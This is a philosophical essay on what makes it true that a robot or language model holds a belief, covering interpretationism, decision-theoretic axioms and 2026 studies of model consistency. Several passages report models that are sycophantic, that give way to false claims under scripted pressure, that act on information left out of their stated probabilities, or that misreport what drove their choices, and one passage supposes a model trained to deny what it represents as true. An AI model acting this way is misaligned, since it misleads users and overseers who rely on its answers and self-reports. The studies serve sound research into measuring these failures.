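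In the first part of *Normativity and Judgement* (Papineau and Tanney 1999), Papineau denies that functions are normative. His knuckles may have evolved for hitting people, but it does not follow that he ought to hit anyone. Similarly, he thinks that our beliefs evolved to track the truth, but that this does not show that they ought to. He compares truth to the speed of a car, which people may value but which is not in itself a value. Millikan, by contrast, thinks that biological functions do provide norms.

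Papineau seems right about the word "malfunction" as the clause would use it. We can replace "the mechanism malfunctioned" with "the mechanism did not do what led training to keep mechanisms of its kind", which is a statement about history.

The phrase "of its kind" needs care, because if a heart is by definition something that can pump blood, an organ that cannot pump is not a heart, so it cannot be a malfunctioning heart. Sullivan-Bissett answers this objection by requiring members of a functional kind to share a structural property, so that a heart can have the right structure and still fail to pump. An engineer could similarly identify the robot's mechanism by its place in the circuitry. This is harder in a large neural network, where one set of weights may contribute to many tasks.

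### Built-in mistakes

Saul Kripke's objection to dispositional theories of meaning also applies to theories of what beliefs are about. He asked what makes it true that someone means addition by "+". Boghossian explains the puzzle with a rival operation called *quus*. x quus y equals x plus y when both numbers are under 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose Kate has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Her past answers fit both operations, so they do not show which one she means.

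A dispositionalist will say that Kate means addition by "+" because she would answer "125" if asked for 68 + 57. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. If Kate always forgets to carry, she will answer "115". If she means whatever operation fits all her dispositions, then 115 is the correct answer for that operation, and she has not made a mistake. Similarly, if a robot tends to mistake the third drawer for the second in poor light, its record "second drawer" might mean "second drawer, or third drawer in poor light", which would be true in both cases. To avoid these results, a dispositionalist has to separate the dispositions that determine meaning from those that produce errors.

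One reply is to consider only ideal conditions, which have to exclude all the background beliefs that could lead to a mistake. These conditions may be easier to state for one simple concept at a time. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* defends the view that someone has the concept "and" if they would infer according to certain rules in certain counterfactual circumstances. One such rule takes us from "it is cold and wet" to "it is cold". The paper treats the number and variety of the apparent exceptions as the main difficulty.

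Another reply, which uses masks and finks, is that Kate is disposed to answer "125" but her forgetfulness masks the disposition, much as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that this reply fails because packing material is outside the glass and removable, whereas at least some of the dispositions that interfere with following a rule are intrinsic to the person and relatively permanent.

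Whether their argument succeeds depends partly on whether something inside an object can mask or remove its dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sungho Choi's example of an object with the microstructure of a fragile glass and an intrinsic property that would remove this microstructure as soon as anything struck the object. Choi thinks the object is not fragile, but several philosophers disagree. Lewis allows that an object could have both a disposition to break when struck and a disposition not to, with a separate internal basis for each. If so, Kate can be disposed to answer both "125" and "115", but we still need to know which of the two dispositions shows what she means.

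Language models can have both kinds of obstacle. An instruction in a prompt is like the packing material, because anyone with access can delete it. A habit trained into the weights is more like forgetting to carry. Suppose a model's internal activity represents P as true, but training has taught the model to deny P in every conversation. On Lewis's view, the model may have both dispositions, and he gives no reason to call the denial the interference. A functional theory might call it that if it could show that training gave the representation the function of tracking the truth and the denial the function of pleasing people.

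Kripke's objection matters more for explaining meaning from scratch than for rewording the robot's criterion. A tester who uses intentional vocabulary can assume that "second drawer" refers to the second drawer, without working this out from the robot's behaviour.

Kripke also objects that meaning addition settles what a speaker *should* answer, not what they *will* answer, and better data about dispositions could not meet this objection. Boghossian replies that meaning addition settles neither. Someone who means addition may deliberately give an answer they know is false without changing what their words mean. Boghossian does not extend this reply to belief, because he thinks the norm of believing only what is true holds whatever we want or decide.

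## Must a system be measured against what it ought to believe?

Interpretationists explain why "reason" is so hard to remove from the criterion. They think attributing any belief involves comparing a system with a rational believer, so a norm would be present even without an "unless" clause. The machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder (2026) applies this idea to language models. He sees no way to avoid "some specification of a normative standard" because, he argues, we can make sense of any behaviour if we are free to attribute sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences.

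### Too many interpretations

The nursing robot's trip to the second drawer fitted two opposite pairs of beliefs and desires, and an interpreter can likewise find beliefs and desires to fit anything else it might do. If it rolls into the linen room and spins in circles, the interpreter can say that it wants the pills and believes that spinning there will make them appear.

Listening to what the robot says does not solve the problem, because the interpreter also has to work out what its words mean. Suppose it says "drawer two" whenever the pills are in the third drawer from the top. It may be wrong about where the pills are, or it may be right but counting from zero, as many programmers do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Davidson's remark that someone who interprets a speaker from scratch must produce "simultaneously a theory of belief and a theory of meaning".

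Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*, on which we should choose the interpretation that makes the speaker most intelligible as a rational agent. The more charitable interpretation is that the robot is counting from zero, because this makes hundreds of its statements true. As Curry explains, Davidson thought that what someone believes just *is* what the most charitable interpretation attributes to them, so charity is more than a useful method for discovering beliefs.

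Dennett's rule is to treat the system as a rational agent, give it the beliefs it ought to have in view of its purposes, information and abilities, and predict that it will act on them. If a nurse has told the robot that the pills are in the cupboard, and its microphone works, it ought to believe her, so the interpreter predicts that it will go to the cupboard. Dennett holds that the best interpretation is the one that predicts the most behaviour. He accepts that two interpretations could tie, leaving no fact about which is right, but Davidson thought that equally good interpretations could differ only as Fahrenheit and Celsius do.

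Lewis, in an article of 1974 called "Radical Interpretation", imagined that we knew every physical fact about a man named Karl and had to work out what he believes, wants and means. He proposed several constraints on the answer, including these:

- Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does (*rationalization*);
- he should believe and want what he ought to, which Lewis took to be roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place (*charity*);
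- his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say (*manifestation*).

All three constraints contain a word that at least looks normative. If we replaced the one in the charity constraint with what we would in fact have believed in Karl's place, the constraint would again count against a robot that knew more than we do.

### Explaining what language models do

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. They first defend the rival view that a model is like a library or a photocopier, which transmits what people have written but has no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because of its causal connection to the author's words, even if the copier ran by accident. A simple program that swaps one name for another could turn a sentence about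 Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, but it has meaning because its words and grammar come from human text.

This explanation does not easily account for new names for new things. Suppose a language model writes a computer program, names one part of it "Marlow", and uses the name correctly from then on. No earlier text used "Marlow" for that part, so the name cannot have inherited its referent. The model's behaviour would be easy to explain if the model *intended* to refer to that part.

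Lederman and Mahowald write that, for an interpretationist, the model has such intentions if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The model does not have to be conscious or intelligent, and no particular part of it has to correspond to each belief. They judge an explanation by weighing its complexity against its accuracy about what the system would do in other circumstances. They accept that very simple creatures may have beliefs by this standard.

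Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman propose a more detailed standard in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. According to Berger and Dung's *Mask or Mind?* (2026), their standard is that the right theory of a model's beliefs and desires is the one that scores best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. These criteria can conflict. "The model will say something" is always accurate but very imprecise. A complete list of the model's weights determines how likely each possible answer is, but nobody could use it to work out an answer by hand. "It thinks the pills are in the cupboard and wants to help" is less accurate than the list of weights but far easier to use.

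The score also depends on how much behaviour a single set of beliefs has to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein had suggested treating each session as a separate agent, and Goldstein later wrote in a comment on a newsletter by pauldfr that he and Lederman also take this view. Each set of beliefs then has to explain only one conversation.

"Well explained" and "scores best" are judgements of theories about the model, not of the model itself. The best theory of a terrible reasoner predicts its terrible reasoning. But Wilder would say that good predictions are not enough. A clock is predictable but has no beliefs. To explain behaviour *by beliefs*, we need some account of how beliefs, desires and actions are supposed to fit together, and he thinks this account has to describe an idealised rational agent. So the question is whether anyone can describe that agent without normative vocabulary.

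### Axioms instead of "ought"

Decision theorists describe it with axioms. One consequence of the axioms of probability is that an agent's confidence in a proposition P and its confidence in not-P add up to 1. Suppose a system will pay 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if P is true, and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if P is false. If it buys both, the results are:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
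| Price of the two tickets | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Return on the ticket for P | 1 | 0 |
| Return on the ticket for not-P | 0 | 1 |
| Result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The system loses 0.20 whatever happens. Its prices add up to 1.20, so if we take them as its degrees of confidence, they do not fit the axioms. We can calculate the loss and see that 1.20 is more than 1 without judging, as many people would, that the system ought not to have such prices.

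A language model has no use for winnings, but there are other ways to obtain the numbers. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose an account of a model's degrees of belief that uses only the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Suppose that a method of this kind gives a model confidence 0.70 in P and 0.50 in not-P. The Brier score, which penalises confidence by its squared distance from the truth, can then take the place of money:

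- If P is true, the total penalty is 0.30² + 0.50² = 0.34. Confidences of 0.60 and 0.40 would have cost only 0.32.
- If P is false, the total penalty is 0.70² + 0.50² = 0.74. Confidences of 0.60 and 0.40 would have cost only 0.72.

The model's confidences are therefore less accurate than an available alternative that adds up to 1, whichever way the facts turn out.

Leonard Savage proved a more ambitious result in 1954. He started with preferences among *acts* rather than with prices or stated probabilities. An act determines an outcome for each possible state of the world. For example, going to the second drawer leads to finding the pills if they are there and to a wasted trip if they are not. Savage's axioms require the agent to rank all acts without cycles. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, the axioms also require that changing that shared outcome does not affect which act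 the agent prefers. There are several other axioms, some mainly technical.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all of them, there is exactly one probability function P, and one utility function U (apart from the choice of zero and unit), such that the agent prefers act f to act g if and only if f has the higher expected utility. When there are finitely many outcomes, we can think of this as a sum over the relevant states s:

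Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × U(g(s))

The theorem shows that if an agent's choices fit together well enough, it chooses *as if* it had definite degrees of confidence and strengths of desire, and we can work out both from its choices. It does not show that the agent calculates anything. Wilder suggests that we can call the probability function representing these degrees of confidence the agent's belief.

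It does help with the robot's two belief-desire pairs, because Savage's agent has preferences about a very wide range of acts, including acts with the same outcome in every state. Accepting the pills from a nurse who is holding them out is one such act. If the robot would rather accept them than refuse them, it wants the pills, and its trip to the second drawer is then evidence that it believes they are there.

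Wilder's normative standard can therefore also serve as a description. "This robot's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms" is true or false whether or not anybody ought to satisfy the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about whether rationality is normative and whether logic sets standards for how we ought to reason. A tester can check the robot's preferences without resolving either disagreement.

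### Which axioms?

A critic can reply that people choose these axioms because they seem to be the right way to think. Daniel Ellsberg described a case in which the choice matters. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability function fits both preferences if these people simply want to win, because the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse.

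An interpreter who insists on Savage's axioms has to say that these people have no definite degrees of confidence about the colours. One who uses weaker axioms can give them a range of probabilities for black, from 0 to 2/3, and explain that they dislike betting when the range is wide. The interpreter can justify using the weaker axioms solely on the grounds that they predict the bets that many people make, even if the caution behind those bets is foolish. Preferring the axioms because the caution seems reasonable would bring back a norm.

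Other choices are harder to justify by prediction alone. Savage's probabilities are unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same value in every state. Suppose the robot chooses between two drawers as if it were 90% confident that the pills are in the second and 10% confident that they are in the first. It would make exactly the same choices if it were 50% confident in each drawer and cared nine times as much about finding the pills in the second as in the first, because 0.5 × 9 and 0.5 × 1 are in the same ratio as 0.9 and 0.1. We naturally reject this interpretation as silly, but it is also more complicated, since it adds a peculiar desire that predicts nothing new.

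The most serious difficulty is deciding what counts as an outcome. Suppose the robot takes the stairlift rather than the ramp, the ramp rather than the lift, and the lift rather than the stairlift. Its preferences seem circular, but an interpreter can remove the circle by saying that taking the ramp *when the lift was available* and taking it *when the stairlift was available* are different outcomes, which the robot values differently. If interpreters may always draw such distinctions, the axioms rule out no pattern of choices. The philosopher John Broome has argued that we should distinguish outcomes only where it would be rational to prefer one to the other. If he is right, applying the axioms requires a judgment about what it is rational to prefer, even though the axioms themselves contain no normative vocabulary.

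I think a descriptive rule can mostly settle which outcomes to distinguish. The interpreter may distinguish two outcomes only when doing so helps her predict choices she has not yet seen. "The lift when a patient needs it" passes, because it helps her predict that the robot will also give way to patients in corridors. Distinctions that remove the circle fail if they only restate the three choices we started with.

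The same rule helps with the robot that treats coats, the weather and the number of letters in a word as signs of where the pills are. Savage's axioms do not exclude this robot, because they allow any probabilities that fit together. Goldstein and Lederman's score counts against attributing such beliefs to it. To predict the robot's answers, an interpreter would have to attribute a separate strange opinion for every trigger, and a bare list of triggers and answers would predict just as much, so attributing beliefs adds nothing. By contrast, if a robot has discovered that rain delays deliveries, that one belief predicts that it will check the forecast, order early and warn the nurses. Attributing that belief scores well, however absurd people find the connection.

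This is the best non-normative treatment of the two robots so far, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy is worth giving up for a simpler theory. Different weightings of accuracy and simplicity could give different verdicts on a robot whose strange opinions were only partly connected.

### How close is close enough?

No real believer satisfies the axioms exactly. Wilder concedes that "normative standards are never fully met", by people or by models. Jessica Hullman makes a similar point in the satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, where a speaker protests that the probabilities people report often break the axioms too. The protest comes as the speaker, facing objections to describing language models' "beliefs", retreats to "probability distribution", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and finally "states".

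An interpreter has to decide how much deviation from the probability axioms to allow, because the axioms themselves do not set a limit. If a system's confidences in P and not-P add up to 1.02, it would be too strict to deny that it has a view about P. If they add up to 1.90, it is hard to say what its view is.

Physicists face the same decision whenever they use an idealised model. The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum of length L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, is

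T = 2π√(L/g)

The formula is exact only in the limit of very small swings. A pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side takes about 0.8% longer than the formula predicts. Nobody would notice this in a classroom demonstration, but a clock built on the formula would lose about eleven minutes a day. The clockmaker therefore ought to use a better formula, while the teacher need not. These norms apply to the clockmaker and the teacher, and do not imply that the pendulum ought to do anything.

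In the same way, a hospital may tolerate a total of 1.05 in a robot that fetches blankets but not in one that fetches morphine. Whether the robot counts as having a belief will then depend partly on the hospital's purposes, a dependence Schwitzgebel already accepts. A tester can remove even this dependence by reporting the size of the deviation without a verdict. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, for example, Chen, Jörke and colleagues set out to quantify the inconsistencies in language models' probabilities.

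The two cases differ in one important way. When a pendulum departs from the formula, physicists say the formula is inaccurate. But when somebody pays 1.20 for two tickets that will return 1 between them, we keep the axioms as a standard and say that the buyer has made a mistake. A normativist can argue that holding people to a standard in this way is part of treating them as believers, and that we do nothing like it with idealised models in physics.

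The criterion does not obviously need our habit of calling departures from the axioms mistakes. To decide whether the axioms describe a system well enough for us to attribute beliefs to it, we need to know how far it departs from them. The buyer's departure is 0.20 whether or not we call it a mistake. The normativist needs a further argument that someone who measured the departure but never criticised it would not be talking about *belief*.

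### Norms for interpreters

Timothy Schroeder's distinction between two parts of a norm clarifies this disagreement. As Curry explains it, a *categorization scheme* sorts things into groups, such as rational and irrational, and a *force-maker* gives the sorting its authority. A speed limit, for instance, sorts drivers into those above and below 50 kilometres an hour, and the law gives them a reason to stay below it. A statistician can use a categorization scheme without a force-maker. Schroeder argues that Davidson's theory of mind contains only a categorization scheme. The theory implies that believers are mostly rational, but not that they ought to be. One objection is that some interpretations are better than others on Davidson's theory. Schroeder replies that the same is true when astronomers interpret radio signals as coming from quasars, a reply similar to Putnam's example of cadmium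 in the sun.

Curry thinks this misreads Davidson, who held that beliefs exist only in relation to interpretation, unlike quasars, which exist whether or not astronomers discover them. Davidson also held that an attempt to interpret someone counts as attributing beliefs only if it aims to make that person intelligible. On this reading, the norm applies to interpreters, and belief involves the norm because what you believe depends on how others *ought to interpret* you.

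But an interpretationist need not follow Davidson here. Once we fix a standard such as Goldstein and Lederman's, including the weights, there is a fact about which theory of the robot scores best, even if no interpreter ever works it out. We can still ask why we should care about this score rather than another, but that is a question about which score best captures what people mean by "belief".

Curry's own answer is that people can mean different things when they attribute the same belief. He describes a parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and professes her faith, but says in Bible study that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing". Her priest says that she believes in the resurrection, because he thinks practice is the surest sign of belief. Her deacon goes by what she says and denies that she believes it. They agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. Curry concludes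 that both are right, because she matches the priest's model of the belief but not the deacon's. On his view, an attribution is true if the person's dispositions appropriately match the attributor's own model. "Appropriately" here only distinguishes matches from mismatches, so it doesn't introduce a norm with any authority.

This removes the norm but has a serious drawback. If one laboratory judges what a language model believes by what it says and another by how it acts, "the model believes P" may be true for the first and false for the second, with neither in error. Curry would point out that the two laboratories can agree on all the facts once each describes its own model of belief. That is good advice for writing up experiments, but it means that every dispositional criterion must name whose criterion it is.

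Bruno Mölder tries to avoid this result by appealing to the community. On his *ascription theory*, someone believes P if and only if the belief is "canonically ascribable" to them. Roughly, this means that ordinary people who knew the public evidence would attribute it, and competent members of the community would have no "warranted objections". "Warranted" is one of Gibbard's examples of a normative word. We could instead require that there be no objections that most members would accept after hearing them, which is a fact about the members. But Curry points out that Mölder does not say which community counts. This matters more for language models than for parishioners, since engineers and ordinary users may describe the models quite differently.

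Beisecker (2017), in *Whither Normativity?*, objects that Mölder plays down norms that his theory still needs. Mölder's theory has the advantage that a believer need not behave rationally, but it then needs an explanation of how behaviour can depart so far from the standards we apply to it. Beisecker, following Wilfrid Sellars, explains that the commonplaces about belief resemble rules of conduct, which we teach to children and enforce on one another, rather than rough laws of nature. On this view, people are fairly rational because others have trained them to be, so our practice of interpretation produces their rationality and does not have to assume it.

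Beisecker may well be right about how people become predictable, but a description of trained behavior need not include the rule that teachers enforced to produce it. For example, we can describe how a trained dog behaves without saying how it ought to behave.

He has a better argument about what follows from attributing a belief. He accepts that there are good reasons to look for *sufficient* conditions for belief in scientific vocabulary, as an engineer must to build a believer, but he denies that we can state all the *necessary* conditions that way. If the robot believes that the pills are in the second drawer, it follows that the robot is wrong if they are in the cupboard, and that we may ask it for its reasons. He says that an account that left out these consequences would be "an account of intentionality in name only".

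On this view, a non-normative criterion could correctly say that the robot has the belief *if* it has these dispositions, but should not say "if and only if". That would be enough for a tester who wants to find believers, but not for one who wants to show that a system has no beliefs. Part of the consequence is easy to reword in non-normative terms. "The robot is wrong" need only mean that it believes the pills are in the second drawer and they are not. It is less clear how to reword the claim that the robot owes us its reasons, but it is also less clear that every believer owes reasons, since a dog that expects its dinner does not owe anyone an explanation.

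### Irrational or arational?

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether norms of coherence apply to language models. They distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because they fall short of a standard that applies to them, while a toaster is *arational* because the standard does not apply to it. We cannot tell which kind of failure the loss of 0.20 on the two tickets is, because a vending machine with badly set prices could lose the same amount.

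They argue that coherence norms apply to a model only if it has beliefs, and that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. For example, if you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen, whereas imagining that you are is not defective just because it is false.

Applied to language models, the argument runs as follows:

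1. In *pre-training*, a model learns only to predict text, so its internal states are supposed to help it do that.
2. A false representation of the world could do this as well as a true one, or better if it were simpler.
3. So truth is not the standard for these states, and they are not beliefs, even if they represent the world.
4. Developers then usually *fine-tune* the model, and if the people who rate its answers reward truthfulness, truth can become part of the standard for its states, and the states can become beliefs.

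Hofweber and colleagues conclude that coherence norms apply to some language models but not to others. They allow that developers might give a model the right standard by selecting its pre-training text, not only by fine-tuning it.

The weak point is the step from rewarding truthfulness to having truth as a standard. Raters can only reward answers that seem true to them, whether or not the answers are true. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this kind of training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. By the reasoning in the first step, a fine-tuned model's states would then be supposed to produce answers that please raters, and they would still not be beliefs. To avoid this conclusion, Hofweber and colleagues would have to say which of the things rewarded in training sets the standard, which is the problem of multiple functions again.

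Their view also conflicts with any purely dispositional criterion. Suppose that a pre-trained model, given a few sample questions and answers to imitate, answers every question about the pills exactly as a fine-tuned model does. Suppose it also plans the same routes, draws the same conclusions and changes its answers on the same evidence. On the argument above, the fine-tuned model may have a belief about the pills while the pre-trained model has none. No wording of the robot's criterion, with or without "reason", could distinguish the two models, because they differ only in how they acquired their dispositions. A dispositionalist will take this as a reason to reject the requirement. For the dispositionalist, a system believes something rather than imagining it if it relies on the representation when it answers, plans and infers, and both models do that.

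## How do experiments on language models handle the exceptions?

Before researchers can score a language model's answers, they must decide whether to count a changed answer, a contradiction or a refusal as a failure, excuse it or discard it. Most experiments therefore contain a list of exceptions, though it is usually in the methods section and seldom worded as "unless" clauses.

A tester can sometimes easily avoid the evidence exception by asking each question in a fresh conversation, so that the model has the same information every time. A change of answer then can't be a response to new evidence, and the tester doesn't have to define evidence. This method doesn't work with a nurse, because she remembers the previous question.

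### Same information, different questions

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the probabilities they report. They gave GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout 200 cases from each of four medical tasks. In one fresh conversation, the model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition such as structural heart disease. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

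If the reported probability p is what the model believes, it should contain everything the model knows about the patient's true state θ. The model's action a should then tell an observer nothing more about θ:

P(θ | a, p) = P(θ | p)

Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the disease in forty of them. If those forty are ill more often than the other sixty, the model had information that it left out of its reports.

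All sixteen combinations of model and task failed this test, most by a small margin. Taking the model's action into account reduced the error in predicting patients' true states by about 15% on average for Llama 4, and by 5% or 6% for the other models. A second test checked whether models move towards actions that suit ill patients as the probability they report rises. Nine combinations clearly met this condition, six were consistent with a weaker version of it, and one violated it.

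Yamin and colleagues excuse random choices, unusual preferences, aversion to risk and reluctance to depart from a default. They do this by comparing the model with a broad class of "near-rational" agents, who choose the probability q(a) of each action so as to maximise

Σ q(a) × EU(a) − C(q)

EU(a) is the expected utility of an action given the agent's beliefs, and C is a penalty whose form determines how the agent falls short of maximising expected utility. The only detail of the case that may affect an action's value is whether the patient is ill. Without this limit, a critic could explain anything the model did as a preference for doing exactly that in that case, and the criterion would rule nothing out. The name of the class includes "rational", but the formula defines the class without using the word.

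Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, went further. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model gave sixteen outputs per case, three of them estimates of probability and thirteen of them decisions. Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could account for all sixteen. For decision j, their formula is

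logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

where logit(x) means log(x / (1 − x)). The number α lets a model be more reluctant to say yes to some kinds of question, and β lets it be noisier on some than on others. But β must be positive, so a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Here too the restriction keeps the theory from being empty, since without one a single number could encode any behaviour at all.

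For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, an observer who inferred z from some of the outputs could order the others correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. They also tended to act only at higher confidence when the prompt described the action as a bet, even if the payoffs were equivalent. Smolin and Wilder "do not take a stance" on whether this is rational, because it could be risk aversion. They estimate α from the data instead. Wilder thinks a normative standard is unavoidable, but applying this exception doesn't require judging whether the model's caution is justified.

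The experimenters also made a less visible exception by excluding every case in which a program could not read all sixteen answers. This removed no cases for GPT-5.6 Terra but 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's werewolf cases. An unreadable answer may be a formatting error, or it may come from a model with no settled view, so the rule could make the weaker models look better than they are.

A better approach, where possible, is to remove the suspected obstacle and test again. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) does this for a different ability, confirming what a user has said they believe. Ten models often failed at this when the user's belief was false, apparently because they were checking the facts instead. Telling them not to check facts raised their accuracy and telling them to do so lowered it, which indicates that the models had the ability but something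 was interfering with it.

Even a fresh conversation doesn't hold everything fixed, because many models reason at length before they answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models produce several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. It is unclear whether that variation is instability or a response to evidence the model worked out for itself, and a tester scoring it has to decide which.

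*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* offers a way to excuse some mismatches between language models' statements and their choices. Four small models, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. A statistical model fitted to earlier choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones. But the attribute that a language model named as most important had the most influence in the statistical model only 61.0% of the time.

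Some of these mismatches were near-ties. The model named the wrong attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two most influential attributes were closest in influence, compared with 11.0% in the quarter where they were furthest apart. This excuse is purely statistical, but it is more specific than "usually" because it predicts which mismatches to expect. The rest look like real failures of self-report. In 314 mismatched cases, deleting the information about the inferred attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute.

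### Pressure without evidence

None of this shows whether a model would keep a belief if somebody argued against it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this for beliefs that much else depends on. They suggest that a believer should keep such a belief even when unable to answer an objection to it. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Each model first rejected a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat" or "2 + 2 = 5", and then faced up to twenty scripted challenges. Some challenges appealed to friendship, while others argued that the model merely repeats its training data, exploited its earlier concessions, or criticised its way of arguing.

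The newer models were harder to persuade. In material accompanying an earlier version of the paper, Sokol and colleagues reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted on all five subjects, while GPT-5-mini gave way on all five. GPT-5.2 gave way about the Moon landings, however, when they instructed it to be "friendly". The revised paper reports that all sixteen models eventually gave way, the most resistant only after the experimenters began criticising how the models argued.

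Sokol and colleagues count a model as giving way if it endorses the false statement or openly suspends judgement. They make exceptions for a model that accepts the statement as a hypothesis, or that admits uncertainty while still affirming the truth. These are interference exceptions, and they contain no normative words. Sokol and colleagues concede that a model might also be playing along without saying so, which their coding would miss.

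They do not excuse anything as a response to evidence, because the script contains no "proposition-specific counterevidence". This is how they separate pressure from evidence, but checking what each message is about isn't enough to apply the rule. One of the challenges denies that the model's belief is true ("I am telling you it is not"), which is testimony about the proposition, like the nurse's message about the pills. It doesn't count as evidence here only because a stranger's word is worth so little against everything else the model has learned about the shape of the Earth.

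The sceptical challenges are harder to dismiss. One of them was "If the data is wrong, you are wrong". Bad training data would be what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, because it would be a reason to doubt whatever the model had learned from it without being evidence that the Earth is flat. The friendly GPT-5.2 concluded that it had no justified degree of confidence in the Moon landings, and that it would say 50% if forced to give a number. Philosophy students sometimes argue themselves into the same position. Scoring it as a failure requires a judgement that the sceptical argument was not good enough. Sokol and colleagues made that kind of judgement when they chose propositions that a model "should reasonably treat as non-negotiable".

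Their scoring is also strict. They ran each dialogue five times and counted a single failure as failing the test. If a model failed independently in one dialogue out of ten, five dialogues would include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The result therefore shows that no model's belief was *invariably* safe, which is all they conclude. A model that maintains a belief through fifteen turns of this treatment may well meet Schwitzgebel's condition of being "relatively stable".

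### Varying the support for a claim

Several studies from 2026 compare how a model responds to pressure with how it responds to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines a pressure message as one that disagrees without supplying new information, such as "are you sure?", and an evidence message as one that supplies new information relevant to the question. This distinction is less clear than it seems, because users are sometimes right, so their disagreement provides some information. People also indicate how they know something by the way they say it, so *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) varies the form, evidential basis, certainty and tone of users' claims separately.

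In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) treat support as a matter of degree. They gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), and added a claim favouring one answer. They attributed the claim to the user, a third party, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool, or stated how often its source had been right before. The models followed the claim more often when the stated accuracy was higher. When the user and a more credible source disagreed, models that changed their answers usually sided with the source. It made little difference whether the models expected the user to see the answer, which suggests that they were not just trying to please the user.

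Averaged over questions that the models had first answered correctly and questions that they had first answered wrongly, the two Claude models came out as follows:

| | Adopts the user's suggestion | Adopts a credible source's suggestion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% | 20 points |

A criterion that required only stable answers would rank Opus 5 far ahead of Sonnet 5. The ranking is less clear if the criterion makes an exception for answers that change in response to evidence. Sonnet 5 gives in to users much too easily, but it distinguishes good support from poor support somewhat better than Opus 5, which is hard for anyone to persuade. Prompts that told models not to be sycophantic had a similar drawback, because they also made the models less likely to accept corrections from credible sources.

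Shapira and colleagues call a revision "warranted" if the support available at the time was good enough, whether or not the new answer is correct. "Warranted" is a normative word, but their stated accuracy rates suggest a way to replace it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a question has ten options, and that a model gives its own answer a confidence of 0.7 and the suggested answer 0.1. Suppose also that a mistaken source picks one of the nine wrong options at random. If the source is right 90% of the time, the standard Bayesian rule changes the model's confidence in the suggested answer to

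(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1/9) = 0.9

If the source is right only 20% of the time, the suggested option's probability is 0.2, and the model's own answer remains more probable, at about 0.62. A tester could choose to excuse a change of answer only if the suggested option becomes more probable than the model's own. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) trains models to follow a roughly similar rule, which depends on the model's prior confidence and includes rejecting a source that the prompt describes as unreliable.

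The tester needs to know the model's confidence before the suggestion arrives. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent write down its claims, evidence and confidence before it reads the user's reply. This is meant to make the agent less sycophantic, but a tester could also use the record to compare a change of mind with what the model itself had considered relevant.

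Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, send evidence and pressure separately and together, with both favouring the same conclusion. Suppose that a model puts the probability that a patient needs antibiotics at 40% with neither, 70% with evidence alone, 50% with pressure alone and 80% with both (again, invented figures). Its response to each is an average of two differences:

- evidence: ½ × [(70 − 40) + (80 − 50)] = 30 points;
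- pressure: ½ × [(50 − 40) + (80 − 70)] = 10 points.

They applied this design to 36 scenarios, with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B as the main models. Broad differences between models often depended on how the question was asked. Some instructions meant to reduce the effect of pressure made models move in the direction opposite to the pressure. If the test had counted only the cases where models gave in, this movement would have looked like steadiness.

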